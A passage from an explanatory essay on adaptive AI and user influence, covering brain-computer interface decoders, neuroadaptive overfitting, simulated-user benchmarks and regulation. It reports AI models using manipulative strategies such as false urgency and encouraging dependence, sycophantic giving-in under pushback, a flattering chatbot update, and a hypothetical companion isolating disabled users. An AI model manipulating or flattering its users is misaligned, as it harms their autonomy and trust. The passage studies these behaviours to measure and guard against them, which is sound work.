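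Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, measured this effect using a decoder that had to match recordings of brain activity to the right clip of speech from among 1,464. Adding context raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. When the decoder had first ranked the right clip second or third, a large lead for its top choice after adding context meant that choice was more likely to be right. Context corrected 84% of the initial mistakes with the largest leads and 42% of those with the smallest. The pattern reversed when the right clip had first ranked between 21st and 50th, where context corrected 0.55% of the mistakes with the largest leads and 1.37% of those with the smallest. In nearly half of the errors that remained, the right clip had started below 20th place. Zhang and Liu analyzed existing recordings, so nobody was trying to speak through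 the system or could object to its choice.

Errors that look certain can also get into the training data. Card and colleagues retrained their decoder partly on sentences that the man had confirmed as correct. The decoder also kept learning during the day, adopting an update only if the new version did better on sentences it had set aside. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on correct labels. A tired user who confirms "water" to save effort teaches the decoder the wrong word, and testing it on set-aside sentences with the same mistake won't reveal the error. The man had instructions to confirm only exact matches, which should have kept such cases rare.

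### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a name to the general failure. Neuroadaptive overfitting occurs when an interface adapts to short-term signs of success, such as quick acceptance or low effort, while drifting away from the user's durable goals. In symbols, a change in the assistance produces

Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0,

where *P* is short-term performance and *G* is a durable outcome that someone specified in advance. The way the AI assists must also have changed in response to the user. A robot that always lifts a patient's arm too much is over-assisting. One that learns to lift more whenever the patient hesitates, so that the patient completes more reaches and recovers less strength, is overfitting.

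Nagarajan proposes a gate that selects one of three modes of assistance based on the evidence for what the user wants, the stakes, and the user's fatigue and goals.

- **Fast.** The evidence is strong and little is at stake, so the AI completes the word or smooths the movement.
- **Guarded.** The evidence is uncertain, so the AI shows ranked alternatives or asks for a light confirmation.
- **Slow.** The uncertainty or the stakes are high, so the AI asks explicitly, does nothing or hands back control.

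This is a proposal. Nagarajan reports no experiment and leaves the thresholds to whoever builds the gate. A simple cost comparison suggests how a designer might set one. If the AI is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *C* and asking costs *c*, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *c*.

If asking takes 2 seconds and switching on the wrong light takes 5 seconds to undo, the AI should ask only when *p* is below 0.6. If a wrong message to a doctor takes 10 minutes to sort out, the AI should ask whenever *p* is below 0.997.

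Zhang and Liu's results show how such a gate could fail. If *p* comes from scores that already include the context, the gate will select the fast mode for some of the worst errors. Keeping the brain evidence and the context separate worked better. A system that used both could offer a short list of candidates 74.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one that used only the combined lead, and 92% of the lists from each system contained the right answer.

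Fixing the durable goal in advance also causes trouble. Card and colleagues' participant gradually switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, because it was less tiring. In tests, accuracy fell from over 99% to 96.5% while speed rose from 31 to 50 words a minute. If his clinicians had set accuracy as the durable goal, the switch would have looked like a loss, although he had chosen it. The goals need a revision date, for the same reason that Alice's instruction about fast food needed one.

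### Limits and their price

| Limit during use | What it guards against | What it can cost someone who depends on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Slower updates | An AI that chases every fluctuation | Poor control for longer after their signals shift |
| Confirmation when intent is unclear | Words or movements they did not mean | Time and effort, mostly on days when they are already tired |
| A cap on assistance | An AI that takes over | Tasks they cannot do alone |
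| A visible, editable profile | Wrong guesses about them that persist | Laborious editing, perhaps with a carer watching |
| A way back to earlier settings | Lasting effects of a bad update | An old decoder that no longer fits their signals |

Designers can reduce the drawbacks of slower updates by updating different parts of the system at different rates. Madduri and colleagues found that people tracked a target better with a slowly adapting decoder, but brain signals vary from day to day, and Card and colleagues' decoder began adjusting to each new day after five or six sentences. The part that tracks the signals can update quickly, while the parts that set how much help to give or predict which phrases the user likes can update only after weeks of evidence, because preferences seldom change overnight and mistakes there are harder for the user to notice.

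Confirmation slows the user only slightly if it is rare. The man's sentences averaged 10.7 words, so at 56 words a minute each took about 11.5 seconds. Adding 3 seconds to every sentence would slow him to 44 words a minute, but adding 3 seconds to one sentence in ten would slow him only to about 55.

A cap can guarantee that the user is able to stop the device. Suppose an arm moves at

*v* = (1 − *g*)*v*(user) + *g**v*(AI),

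where *g* is the AI's share of control and both sides can command the same top speed. If *g* never exceeds one half, a user who pushes fully the other way can always cancel the AI's movement. But this guarantee is worth little to someone whose signals are too weak to push fully, and those are the people who need the most help. The UCLA participant might lose the arm task again under such a cap. Even so, designers should not assume that users want as much help as possible. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites evidence that people preferred more control over a robot even though high autonomy can outperform them.

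Khajehnejad and colleagues want users to be able to inspect, correct, delete or switch off whatever a speech interface stores about them. Each entry should also record what the AI had offered, so that the user can spot a mistaken conclusion. The privacy mode in Card and colleagues' system stops recording altogether, so those hours can't be used for training or monitoring.

Restoring the machine's earlier settings does not undo what the user has learned from working with the newer version. It is safer to restore only the settings that govern assistance and phrasing, and keep the latest calibration to the user's signals. Users also need a backup in case the whole system fails. The man in the study could type with a head-controlled mouse, but only at 6.3 words a minute, about a ninth of his speed with the implant.

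### How far to trust a simulated user

Before release, developers can have the AI talk to thousands of simulated users without risk to anyone. Williams and colleagues used this method to show that training an AI on approval can make it manipulative. Two benchmarks from 2026 use the same method to test finished models.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a person seeks support or advice. Each model also received a hidden instruction about its main aim. After four turns, an AI judge scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency or encouraging dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 did not, although it ranked second in general capability among the 12 models with a ranking, so a more capable model need not be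 more manipulative. All five models now have stronger successors. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations.

The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept their independence, and this rating fell as manipulation rose (a correlation of −0.89). This may not show that manipulation works, because GPT-4o played every user and the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation. The judge may have rated independence lower simply because it had detected manipulation.

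Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, test sycophancy over five exchanges with a simulated user who pushes back. The judge scores agreement with false or unsupported claims separately from warmth, so a model doesn't fail for acknowledging that someone is upset. Under sustained pressure, the eight models tested either gave in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. These results are weak evidence of how often models give in during ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed.

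Old tests can make a model seem less sycophantic than it is. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran an earlier style of sycophancy test on recent models and reports rates of zero in 22 of 24 comparisons, which it attributes to the test having become too easy. Developers should also test the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to models through their apps and through the API that programmers use, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. Assistants with a memory need longer tests, such as the benchmark for self-improving personal agents in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026).

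Simulated users can reveal that a model can behave badly, and they are useful for comparing two versions of it. They provide much weaker evidence of how often real people would encounter the behaviour, and even weaker evidence of whether it would change them, because a language model playing a gambler has no preferences that could drift. A developer could check a simulator by having it predict the results of a past experiment on real people, such as the one on X's feed. If it gets the size of the shift wrong, or predicts a shift when people turned the algorithm off, its forecasts for a new system deserve little weight.

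### Small groups and replayed signals

An average rate of harm can hide serious harm to a minority of users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a type of bad advice, and a model gives it to 75% of them and to 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 2.5%, which developers might mistake for noise. A random sample would need about 3,000 testers to include 60 susceptible people. Even if none of the 60 were harmed, the true rate among susceptible people could still be as high as 5%. Developers should therefore recruit or simulate susceptible users and report their results separately. For a speech interface, the groups to check include people with weak signals and people who do not speak English at home, because a confidence threshold tuned on one group may fail in another.

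For brain-computer interfaces, Nagarajan recommends holding the brain signal constant while varying the assistance. The evaluator records a user's attempts at known sentences and runs the same recording through the decoder alone, the decoder with a language model, and the decoder with a language model that can ask for confirmation. Any difference in the output must come from the assistance. If the language model corrects 60 sentences in 1,000 but introduces errors into 20 that were right, accuracy rises by four percentage points, and the evaluator can read those 20 to see what the user would have seemed to say.

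Replaying works less well for a cursor, because the user would have steered differently if the cursor had moved differently. With a cursor, the evaluator has to vary the assistance live and in random order. Neither method measures how months of assistance affect the user, and measuring that still requires a holdout group or a washout.

### What to watch after release

Nagarajan lists measures developers could track, though most of them can improve for bad reasons. They include how often users override the AI, how long corrections take, how much help the AI gives and whether users feel the words are their own.

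| Change in the log | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | The AI guesses better | The user has stopped checking | In practice sessions, include known errors and count how many the user catches |
| Fewer corrected sentences | The decoder is more accurate | The user settles for near misses | Prompt sentences, so that the intended words are known |
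| Less effort | The device is less tiring | The user is losing skill or strength | Reduce the assistance for a short, supervised trial |
| More suggested phrases | The suggestions suit the user | The user's taste has shifted towards them | Offer stored options again, with equal effort |

The figures from Card and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly monitoring could detect a problem. The man produced about 410 sentences on each day he used the system and corrected about 13% of them overall. If only chance affected his daily correction rate, its standard deviation would be about 1.7 percentage points, and a rate above 18% would be a clear warning. Fatigue and topic also affect accuracy, so a real threshold would be higher and should be based on the user's own day-to-day variation.

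An alarm that compares each day with the day before will miss gradual change. A rate that increases by a tenth of a point a day rises six points in two months, though no single day's change looks unusual. The alarm therefore also needs to compare each day's figures with those from a fixed reference period, chosen before the AI has had much time to adapt.

The response should depend on what went wrong. If the interface speaks or moves when the user did not intend it to, it should immediately start asking for confirmation before it acts. Nagarajan's warning sign is that speed rises while the user's sense of authorship, or their performance with less assistance, falls. In that case, the developer should first freeze the AI's learning. The user can then try the current and earlier versions side by side, without knowing which is which, and keep the better one. This is slower than an automatic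 rollback, but replacing a paralysed person's voice overnight could do more harm than the drift, even though OpenAI was right to withdraw a flattering chatbot for everyone at once.

### Users who resist

Users can also protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a person who clicks less often after noticing that their opinion has moved too far. Leaving out the influence of friends, the opinion after a click is

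*x*(new) = α*x*₀ + β*x*(old) + (1 − α − β)*u*,

where *x*₀ is the original opinion and *u* is the position of the recommended content. Without a click, the last term disappears and the other two grow to fill its place, so the opinion moves back towards *x*₀.

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, an original opinion of 0 and content at 1, the opinion of someone who always clicks ends up at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A cautious user halves their chance of clicking whenever their opinion is 0.2 or more from where it began. Every click moves their opinion at least that far, so after three clicks their chance of clicking is an eighth of what it was. This keeps their opinion close to 0 most of the time, but they give up nearly everything the feed has to offer.

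It also depends on people remembering their original opinion and noticing the change as it happens, which is difficult. The model assumes that opinions revert when someone stops clicking, but on X, users' opinions did not revert when the algorithm was turned off.

Some people act together instead. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see. In the paper's model and in simulations with data from the book site Goodreads, fans of popular books who also engaged with neglected ones improved the recommendations for readers with unusual tastes. Such campaigns make clicks a poorer guide to what each person likes, so a developer who reads those clicks as a change in taste will be wrong.

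Neither strategy suits someone with a speech implant. They can ignore a suggested phrase, but they cannot cut back on talking to limit the AI's influence. Too few people have such implants for collective action to have much effect.

### What the rules require

Developers' published rules cover some of the ways an AI can influence its users. OpenAI's specification for model behaviour tells its models not to be sycophantic. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and accepts reliance on the model only where the person would endorse it on reflection. That last standard comes close to a test of which changes in a user are acceptable. But these documents state what a company is aiming for, and its models can fall short. OpenAI already had its rule against sycophancy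 when it released the flattering update in April 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if these techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's introductory text lists brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of subliminal influence and includes harm that builds up over time. It exempts lawful medical treatment, such as rehabilitation with the patient's consent.

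Most of the drift that researchers have measured would probably fall outside the ban. If an assistant gradually leads people to prefer ready-made replies, significant harm would be hard to show. A companion chatbot that learned to isolate disabled users from their friends would be a much stronger case for applying the ban. The Act does not require developers to measure induced preference shifts in general, so a company could comply with the ban without knowing whether its product causes them.

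In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates implanted interfaces as medical devices. Researchers need its permission to study experimental ones in people, and Card and colleagues had to amend theirs before the man's carers could set up the system without a researcher present. For devices on the market, a law passed in 2022 lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and changes within the plan need no new application. The agency's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks.

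A plan of this kind suits recalibration much better than it suits an AI that gradually learns how much to help or how its user likes to sound, because a manufacturer can say in advance what recalibration will change and which accuracy test each update must pass. Khajehnejad and colleagues regard the conflict between continual learning and regulated change as unresolved, and expect manufacturers to favour locked versions and explicit recalibration for now. Locked versions would also make drift easier to study, since any change while a version was locked would have to come from the user, their signals or their surroundings.
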